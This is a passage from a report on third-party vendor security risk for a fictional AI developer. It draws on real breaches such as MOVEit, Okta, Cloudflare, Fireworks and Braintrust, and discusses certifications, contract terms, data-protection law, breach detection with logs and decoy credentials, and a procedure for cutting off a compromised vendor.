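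The evidence on whether ISO 27001 certification prevents breaches is poor. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) measured how share prices reacted to certificates, which shows at most what investors thought of them. In a student thesis, Pandey compared certified and uncertified organizations across 40 major breaches, but a sample of breaches can't show how many certified organizations avoided one.

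### How quickly vendors fix known weaknesses

A vendor can know about a weakness and leave it in place for months. Verizon's 2026 report examined vendors' cloud accounts and found that only 23% of vendors had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication. Half of these individual problems were resolved within a month, but it took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions.

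The first two figures are consistent because a vendor may fix most of its accounts but miss one. An attacker needs only that one account, so the 23% figure matters more to a customer. Verizon doesn't report how many of these weaknesses led to breaches.

A yes-or-no question about second login checks will miss this problem, since a vendor that has them on 95% of its accounts will answer yes. Calder should ask for a list of every account that can open Calder's data, showing which ones lack the check. It can then set a deadline for adding the check to those accounts and ask for the list again.

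Few customers reassess a vendor's security during the contract. Interviewees told Kelso and colleagues that their contracts ran for three to five years and that they couldn't audit a vendor until renewal. A new SOC 2 report each year partly fills the gap, and a security rating can show a sudden decline between reports.

### MOVEit's accreditations

Before Cl0p's 2023 campaign, MOVEit met the compliance requirements of several government agencies and regulated industries. Cybersecurity Dive writes that these certifications helped make it popular with organizations that handle sensitive data. The certifications may therefore have made the campaign larger, because they led more organizations to keep valuable files in the same product.

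MOVEit's accreditations did not ensure that the software was free of serious flaws. The controls they required may still have stopped other attacks, and nobody has compared MOVEit with similar products that lacked them, so we can't conclude that the accreditations were worthless. Asking Progress, which makes MOVEit, could not have revealed a flaw that the company didn't know about.

Testing the code might have done better. Within ten days of the first announcement, the security company Huntress had found more flaws of the same general kind, and Progress had confirmed them, though Huntress had the advantage of knowing where to look. Still, a customer choosing a product that will be exposed to the internet should probably give more weight to a recent, independent test of its code than to another certificate.

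### LiteLLM's change of compliance provider

LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications through Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, according to Digital Today. In March 2026, a pseudonymous group of former customers accused Delve of inventing evidence and steering customers to auditors who approved it without properly checking it. In *Delve*, DeepDelver describes ready-made forms that customers only had to save.

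Delve denied the accusations. According to TechInformed, Delve says that independent auditors issue the final reports, and it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. A few days after the denial, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM. By the end of the month, LiteLLM had decided to leave Delve, recertify through the rival company Vanta and choose its own auditor.

The accusations remain unproven, and they don't establish that LiteLLM's own reports were false. A thorough audit might not have prevented the attack, because the malware came through a compromised security scanner and SOC 2 doesn't specifically require a company to keep every tool it runs at a fixed version. Changing providers didn't stop attackers from getting in again in October.

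The dispute does show that a customer can't tell from a certificate how carefully someone checked the vendor. A customer can ask for the auditor's name, confirm that the auditor is licensed and read the description of the tests. A report that could describe almost any software company is a reason to ask more questions. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the legal consequences themselves.

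### A safer vendor or a smaller loss

Assessment can still be worthwhile because it can help a customer exclude vendors that patch slowly or can't answer basic questions. Preparing for it can also improve the other vendors' security. Small Danish software vendors in *No Silver Bullet* (2025) disliked questionnaires but acknowledged that the questions exposed gaps in their own security. If the contract makes the answers binding, a false answer gives the customer a claim against the vendor.

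Standard requirements also help customers who have little bargaining power. One university in the study by Kelso and colleagues benefited from its state's rule that a vendor had to answer yes to five questions to get the contract. Universities acting together have also persuaded large vendors to make changes, though some vendors forbid customers to share their contract terms.

Passing every review does not change how much data a vendor holds or what it can access. Calder's analytics vendor held 4.38 million records under its old three-year retention period. This example assumes that the vendor has the average 2.35% chance of an incident each year and that a thief would take every record.

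| Calder's choice | Yearly chance of an incident | Records held | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vendor and the data | 2.35% | 4,380,000 | about 103,000 |
| Find a vendor with half the risk | 1.18% | 4,380,000 | about 51,000 |
| Keep the vendor, delete after 30 days | 2.35% | 120,000 | about 2,800 |

Most incidents would expose less than this, but the comparison between the rows holds if thieves take the same share each time. To halve the risk, Calder would also need a much better vendor, and it may not be able to identify one from ratings and certificates. Deleting old records only requires changing settings and checking that it worked.

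The payroll company is different because it has to keep three years of payslips and its own security is their main protection. Calder should spend its limited review time on vendors like this.

### Contract terms that change exposure

The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) advises companies to write security practices into vendor contracts. A promise of "industry-standard security" adds little, since both sides can argue about what it means after a breach. Five terms are more specific and can reduce what a thief gets or how long the thief has access.

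| Term | Useful version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Within 24 hours of suspecting a breach | Promptly after confirming one |
| Logs | Full access records within a day, kept for a year | A summary of the vendor's findings |
| Deletion | By a fixed date, including backups, with proof | On request when the contract ends |
| Fourth parties | Customer's approval before they receive data | A list on the vendor's website |
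| Suspension | Customer may cut access immediately, without penalty | Customer may leave if the vendor fails to fix a fault within 30 days |

The Fireworks breach is the best argument for an early notification deadline. If Fireworks had warned Uber on the day it found the misuse, Uber might have been able to cancel Fireworks' access before the attackers read the drivers' data. The deadline should run from when the vendor first suspects a breach, because confirming one can take weeks, as it did at Okta. Customers will then get some false alarms and some notices with few details, but they can still act on a notice if it lists the credentials that might be at risk.

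Access to logs might have helped Okta's customers too. Okta's investigators missed some downloads, so a summary of their findings would have omitted them, but a customer with the full records for its own files might have spotted them. Vendors will reasonably insist on removing other customers' data before sharing logs, so they need to build a process for doing so before a breach.

Proof of deletion is hard to get. One of Kelso's interviewees estimated that when the university stopped using a service, the vendor confirmed deletion perhaps only half the time. A signed letter confirming deletion is useful in a lawsuit, but the person signing it may not know about every copy. Fireworks retained Notion's chats despite a contractual promise that it would retain nothing.

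Calder could test a vendor's promise to delete data within 30 days by sending it a few invented records and asking it to search for them after that period. If the vendor finds any, deletion has failed. Finding none is some evidence that deletion works in the main system, though backups may still contain copies. The contract should let Calder run this test without warning.

If TIAA's customers had had the right to approve fourth parties (their vendor's own vendors), they might have asked about PBI and its transfer software before Cl0p stole their pension records. But a vendor with thousands of customers can't give each of them a veto over its choice of database. A more realistic contract term is 30 days' notice of any new fourth party, with the right to leave and get a refund. An interviewee told Kelso and colleagues that if the vendor doesn't have to give notice, a university may not learn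 of the change until renewal.

A contractual right to suspend a vendor's access matters even when the customer controls the keys, because an engineer who sees suspicious activity at night may hesitate to disconnect the vendor if that could break the contract. The contract should let the engineer suspend access on suspicion alone.

Small customers often can't get any of these terms. Some vendors refuse to change a contract, so the customer must accept it or buy something else. A customer that accepts can still send the vendor fewer data fields and issue it an access key with narrower permissions, without needing its consent. Even under good terms, compensation comes only after a breach, so it can't protect the data.

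### What the law requires of AI developers

The most detailed duties come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to developers that are based in the EU or offer services to people there. It covers personal data, such as users' chats and contractors' identity documents. A developer may give such data only to vendors that offer sufficient guarantees of security, under a contract with several required terms:

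- The vendor must delete or return the data when the service ends.
- It must give the developer the information needed to check compliance, and allow audits.
- It needs the developer's authorization to use a fourth party. If that authorization is general, it must announce changes so that the developer can object.
- It must bind fourth parties to the same data-protection duties.

The vendor also has to report a personal-data breach to the developer "without undue delay". The law doesn't set a deadline in hours, so a developer that wants to be told within a day has to negotiate that. The law also doesn't give the developer an explicit right to suspend a vendor's access.

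The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty presumably still applies when the model runs on rented machines, but the Act doesn't prescribe terms for the rental contract. The accompanying code of practice gives more detail, including the register of places where a developer stores unreleased weights.

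Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires companies in certain sectors to manage the security of their direct suppliers. It covers cloud and data-centre providers, so it may apply to a developer's hosting providers even if it doesn't apply to the developer. EU rules also require banks and insurers to include audit and exit terms in their technology contracts. A developer that sells to a bank may therefore have to accept such terms, even if it has never asked its own vendors for them.

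California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders. Developers decide what to require of a cloud or inference provider. None of these laws specifies vendor terms for research plans or grading criteria, so a developer has to protect those through its contracts and by limiting what it shares.

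## Noticing a vendor breach and cutting the vendor off

A contract can oblige a vendor to report a breach within a day, but a stolen credential keeps working until somebody cancels it. The exposure window is the time from the first misuse of a credential to the moment it stops working. It has three parts:

- **Detection** runs from the first misuse until somebody notices it.
- **Notice** runs from that discovery until the affected customer hears about it.
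- **Revocation** runs from the warning until every stolen credential has stopped working.

| | Okta's customers, 2023 | Uber, 2026 | Notion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known misuse | 28 September | 7 October | Not published |
| Vendor found the misuse | 16 October | 6 October | Unclear |
| Vendor warned the customer | 19 October | 9 October | 2 November |
| Access ended | 17 to 19 October | 9 October | By 3 November |

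The longest delay at Okta was in detecting the breach, while at Uber it was in being notified. Uber has not named its provider, but TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). If so, the warning took three days to reach Uber, which cut the connection that same day.

Notion gives no date for the theft of its chats. If it happened in the breach of 24 October, the warning came nine days later. Disconnecting Fireworks could prevent further theft but could not recover those chats.

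Uber and Notion both cut the vendor off before they knew what data was affected. On 13 October, four days after severing the connection, Uber established that the attackers had read personal data. Fireworks' first warning to Notion concerned what turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected by the next morning, and three days later Fireworks told it that customer data might be involved. Waiting for confirmation would have left both companies connected to a breached vendor for several more days.

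### IBM's figures

The most widely quoted figures on how long breaches last come from a yearly study by IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes the latest edition, which covers 602 breached organizations. The breaches took place between March 2025 and February 2026 in 17 industries and 16 countries and regions, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

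Cycode's *What the IBM 2026 cost of a data breach report means* reports that supply-chain compromises took an average of 258 days to identify and contain. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives an average of 247 days for all breaches, with 183 days to identify the breach and 64 to contain it. The 11-day difference is small for a study based on interviews.

Both averages are far longer than the windows at Okta and Uber. Containing a breach, as IBM defines it, may involve much more than cancelling a credential, and Okta and Uber may also have been quicker than most. The study excludes undetected breaches and the largest ones. It covered breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management, so Uber's loss of data on more than 149,000 people would have been too big to include.

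Breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million, compared with $5.65 million for longer ones. SecureWorld attributes the difference almost entirely to speed, which seems too strong, because a complicated breach is likely to take longer and also to cost more for other reasons.

### Why valid credentials raise no alarm

Uber's Cloud Security team oversaw the storage that the attackers read, but it received no alert "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials", the company said (Delgado, 2026, *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor*). Someone using stolen credentials may cause no failed logins, but where they connect from, when they connect, and how much data they read can still differ from the vendor's normal activity.

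The customer needs its own logs to see the difference. If it uses the vendor's logs, it relies on the vendor to read them correctly, which Okta at first failed to do. The logs have to show which files or records an account read as well as when it logged in. Amazon's cloud storage, for example, doesn't record each file read unless the customer switches this on and pays for it.

The customer should keep the logs for at least a year, where the vendor's credentials can't delete them. A customer that takes 183 days to identify a breach but keeps logs for only 90 days will have lost the logs from the first three months. None of this helps with data on the vendor's own systems, where the customer has no logs to keep.

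With the logs in place, the security team can record each vendor's usual volume, hours and network addresses, and set an alarm for anything unusual. This works better for automated programs than for people, because a program tends to run the same jobs from the same servers every night, while contractors travel and work odd hours.

The 2025 theft from Cloudflare through Salesloft Drift suggests that addresses are the most useful of the three. The copying took only minutes, so an alarm based on volume would have gone off too late for a person to respond. But the intruder had first logged in from an unfamiliar server days earlier.

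Volume is a better signal when the misuse lasts longer. After the breach at the AI-testing company Braintrust, three customers reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI models, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. Volume might not have exposed the thieves at Uber if the vendor regularly processed licence images in bulk, because one more bulk download could have looked normal.

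### The cost of false alarms

Suppose Calder, the fictional AI developer, monitors 60 vendor credentials for unusual volume, hours and addresses, and each of the three checks gives a false alarm for each credential on 1% of days. Calder will get 1.8 false alarms a day, or 657 a year. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each will take 219 hours, more than five weeks of one person's time. If one real theft happens that year, fewer than one alarm in 600 will be genuine, and the person reading the alarms will probably have stopped expecting a real one.

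Calder could wait to respond until two checks go off for the same credential on the same day. This would cause about seven false alarms a year if the checks were independent, but they aren't, because a vendor that moves to new servers may also copy a lot of data that day. The rule would also miss a thief who downloads a normal amount of data during working hours from an unfamiliar address.

An alarm can suspend the credential automatically, which is the only response quick enough for a theft that takes minutes. If every alarm did this, Calder would break a vendor's connection almost twice a day. It makes more sense to suspend automatically when two checks agree, and to have a person review alarms from a single check for the few credentials that open sensitive data. For a vendor that publishes fixed addresses, an allowlist of those addresses is better still, since nobody has to read an alarm.

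### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks valuable but gives access to nothing. No legitimate program uses it, so almost any attempt to use it means that somebody has found it.

Calder could create a decoy Amazon cloud key with no permissions, leave it in a support ticket or among the secrets it stores with a vendor, and set an alarm for its use. If each vendor gets a different decoy, the alarm also shows which vendor leaked it. This works for data on a vendor's systems, where Calder has no logs, and it could warn Calder before the vendor notices the breach.

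Thieves have done things that would set off such an alarm. The intruder in the Drift campaign searched stolen text for Amazon keys, and thieves who stole two AI keys in October 2026 tested both within 30 minutes. Decoys don't catch a thief who copies files without trying the keys in them, as Cl0p might have done with the MOVEit files. A careful intruder may also suspect a key that is too easy to find.

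Decoys cause few false alarms, though software that scans files for secrets sometimes triggers one by testing the keys it finds. Someone has to keep a list of where the decoys are, or an engineer who finds one during a real breach may waste an hour replacing it.

### The cut-off procedure

Once Calder has good reason to suspect a vendor, it can work through these steps in order:

1. **Suspend access.** Disable the vendor's accounts, keys and network connections, and stop sending it data. Save the logs, and don't delete the accounts, because investigators will want to see what they could open.
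2. **End sessions.** Sign out everyone who is using the vendor's accounts and cancel their tokens, since a session can outlast the account that opened it. Look for new accounts, keys or programs that the intruder may have added.
3. **Replace secrets.** Cover every secret the vendor held or could read, including passwords in old tickets and keys in log files. Start with the ones that open the most, and check that the old ones no longer work.
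4. **Search for use of the old secrets.** Go back to the first known misuse, or earlier if nobody is sure of the date. Keep watching afterwards, because a thief who tries a cancelled key reveals an address to search for elsewhere.
5. **Check the fourth parties.** Ask which of the vendor's own suppliers held Calder's data or could reach it, and whether the intruder came in through one of them.
6. **Restore access in stages.** Begin with the least sensitive connection, using new credentials with a narrower scope, and watch it for a few days before adding the next.

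Suspending the vendor's access comes first because replacing secrets can take days. Calder should not give the vendor any new secrets until the intruder is out of the vendor's systems.

The second breach at Fireworks shows why the fifth step matters. It came through Fireworks' cloud provider, 18 days after Fireworks discovered the first breach. A customer that had reconnected after a week, satisfied that Fireworks had replaced its own credentials, could have lost data in the second breach.

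Deleting data is harder to place in this order. Notion deleted everything it had at Fireworks on 4 November, before either company knew that customers' chats were involved. This protected the data from another theft, but it could have destroyed the only record of what the attackers took. Fireworks still gave Notion the affected dataset on 8 November, so a copy had survived somewhere. A customer should have the vendor set aside a sealed copy for investigators before deleting the rest.

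### Four credentials that Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare followed much of this procedure after the Okta breach of October 2023, but an intruder got in through credentials it had failed to replace. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that the Okta breach had leaked thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all but left four in place, one service token and three service accounts, because it wrongly believed they were unused.

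Cloudflare had replaced all but four of the "thousands" of credentials, which is 99.8% even if "thousands" meant only 2,000. One of the four was a token that gave remote access to its Atlassian software, where staff keep their internal wiki and bug reports. Another was an account with administrator rights over the bug reports. The third was an account that gave access to its source code, and the fourth gave access to an Amazon cloud environment with no customer data or sensitive information.

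| November 2023 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14th, 09:22 | The intruder began testing the credentials |
| 15th, 16:28 | The intruder entered the wiki and the bug database |
| 16th, 14:36 | The intruder created an account that looked like an employee's |
| 22nd, 14:18 | The intruder installed a program for lasting access |
| 23rd, 16:00 | An automatic alert reached the security team |
| 23rd, 16:35 | Staff disabled the stolen administrator account |
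| 23rd, 17:23 | Staff found and disabled the account the intruder had made |
| 24th, 10:44 | Last known activity by the intruder |
| 24th, 11:59 | Staff removed the intruder's program |

Cloudflare was exposed for about ten days and took more than nine of them to detect the intruder. The alert came two minutes after the intruder added the stolen account to a group of administrators; the use of stolen credentials hadn't triggered one. By then the intruder had opened 202 wiki pages and 36 bug reports, looked at 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories, and packed 76 of those 120 for download. Cloudflare treated the 76 as stolen.

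A decoy might have exposed the intruder about a week sooner, since they searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token". Some of the tickets the intruder read were about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. A security team should keep its notes on a breach somewhere the suspect accounts can't open.

The intruder also tried to enter Cloudflare's login system, its customer dashboard and a server at a data centre in São Paulo, but failed each time. Cloudflare credits its access rules and physical security keys, and says the intruder reached no customer data. Cloudflare sells access-control products, but the security firm CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

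Cloudflare believes that the attacker worked for a state and wanted lasting access to its global network. It says it reached this view with colleagues in industry and government, but publishes no evidence. The view fits the intruder's behavior, since the intruder read about how the network was managed, and a criminal who wanted something to sell would have had little reason to do that. If Cloudflare is right, the barriers between its systems held against a state attacker for ten days, a harder test than most vendor breaches provide.

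Because Cloudflare had missed four credentials, a large part of its technical staff worked from 27 November to 5 January to make sure the intruder was gone. They replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and restarted every machine in the global network. Cloudflare also sent the São Paulo equipment back to its manufacturers. They found nothing wrong, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway.

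The credentials were first used almost four weeks after the Okta breach, so Cloudflare had time to cancel them. If a company believes a credential is unused, that is a reason to cancel it immediately. Canceling it will break something only if the belief is wrong, and then someone will soon report the problem.

### The work a vendor breach creates

Braintrust found its breach on 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour. Attackers had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts and had probably reached the keys that customers used to access AI models. Braintrust emailed its customers the next day and recommended that they all replace the AI keys they stored with it. By then it had confirmed harm to one customer, and three others had reported spikes.

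Braintrust was right to ask everyone to replace their keys, since it couldn't tell which ones the attackers had copied. But this meant many companies had to replace keys that nobody had stolen. SecurityWeek quotes Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, who thought Braintrust probably stored keys for Box, Dropbox, Stripe and Notion, among others.

Suppose Calder had stored six AI keys with Braintrust. If it had created them for Braintrust alone, it could replace each one in about ten minutes, or all six in about an hour. If five of Calder's own programs also used each key, an engineer would have to update 30 programs. At 20 minutes each, that would take ten hours, and any program the engineer overlooked would stop working when Calder canceled the old key.

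Braintrust told customers to remove their old keys, add new ones and check the timestamps to confirm the change. A timestamp shows only that Braintrust has a new key. A thief who copied the old key can keep using it, even after it is removed from Braintrust, until the customer cancels it with the company that issued it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

The work of replacing secrets can also pass down a chain of companies. After the theft through Drift, Cloudflare (2025) told its customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case as compromised, including logs, tokens and passwords. Those customers then had to replace any secrets they had shared because of a breach at a company many of them had presumably never heard of.

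### What stops when a vendor is cut off

After Notion disconnected Fireworks, it stopped running open models there and switched off its Insights feature, which gives customers a report on their own AI use. Customers could do without that report for a few weeks. Other vendors are harder to do without, as a list from Calder shows.

| Vendor | What stops | Stopgap |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll company | The next payday | Repeat last month's payments through the bank |
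| Web analytics | Reports on website visits | None needed |
| Support desk | Account lookups for customer tickets | Look up accounts on Calder's own system |
| Data vendor | Grading | Pause the project or use a second vendor |
| Meeting transcriber | Transcripts | Take notes |
| Inference provider | Products that run on its machines | Move them to a second provider |

The vendor that manages employees' logins is the hardest to cut off. If Calder disconnected it without warning, 600 people, including the engineers handling the breach, could lose access to their work. Calder therefore needs a few emergency accounts that don't depend on that vendor. Ending every session and replacing the secrets would probably be better than disconnecting the vendor altogether.

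A second supplier makes it easier to cut off the first. An open model is fairly easy to move because several providers can run it. The second supplier costs money while idle and is one more company that thieves can breach. Calder can limit that risk by signing the contract and testing the connection with invented data, then sending real data only when it needs to switch. It should also check that the two suppliers don't rent machines from the same cloud company.

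Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* and David both advise companies to practise cutting off a vendor, and IBM (2026) recommends testing response plans regularly. None of them measures how much practice helps, but a rehearsal takes little effort. Calder can pick one vendor and a quiet hour, and time how long the vendor's key keeps working after the order to disconnect. It can then list everything that broke, including any connections missing from the vendor register.

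If practice cuts that time from five hours to half an hour, it shortens a 12-day exposure window by less than 2%. Calder would shorten the window far more by noticing the theft a few days earlier. But the last hours can be the worst, because a thief who learns that the vendor has announced a breach has reason to hurry. At one terabyte an hour, the thief would copy 4.5 terabytes in the time that practice saves.
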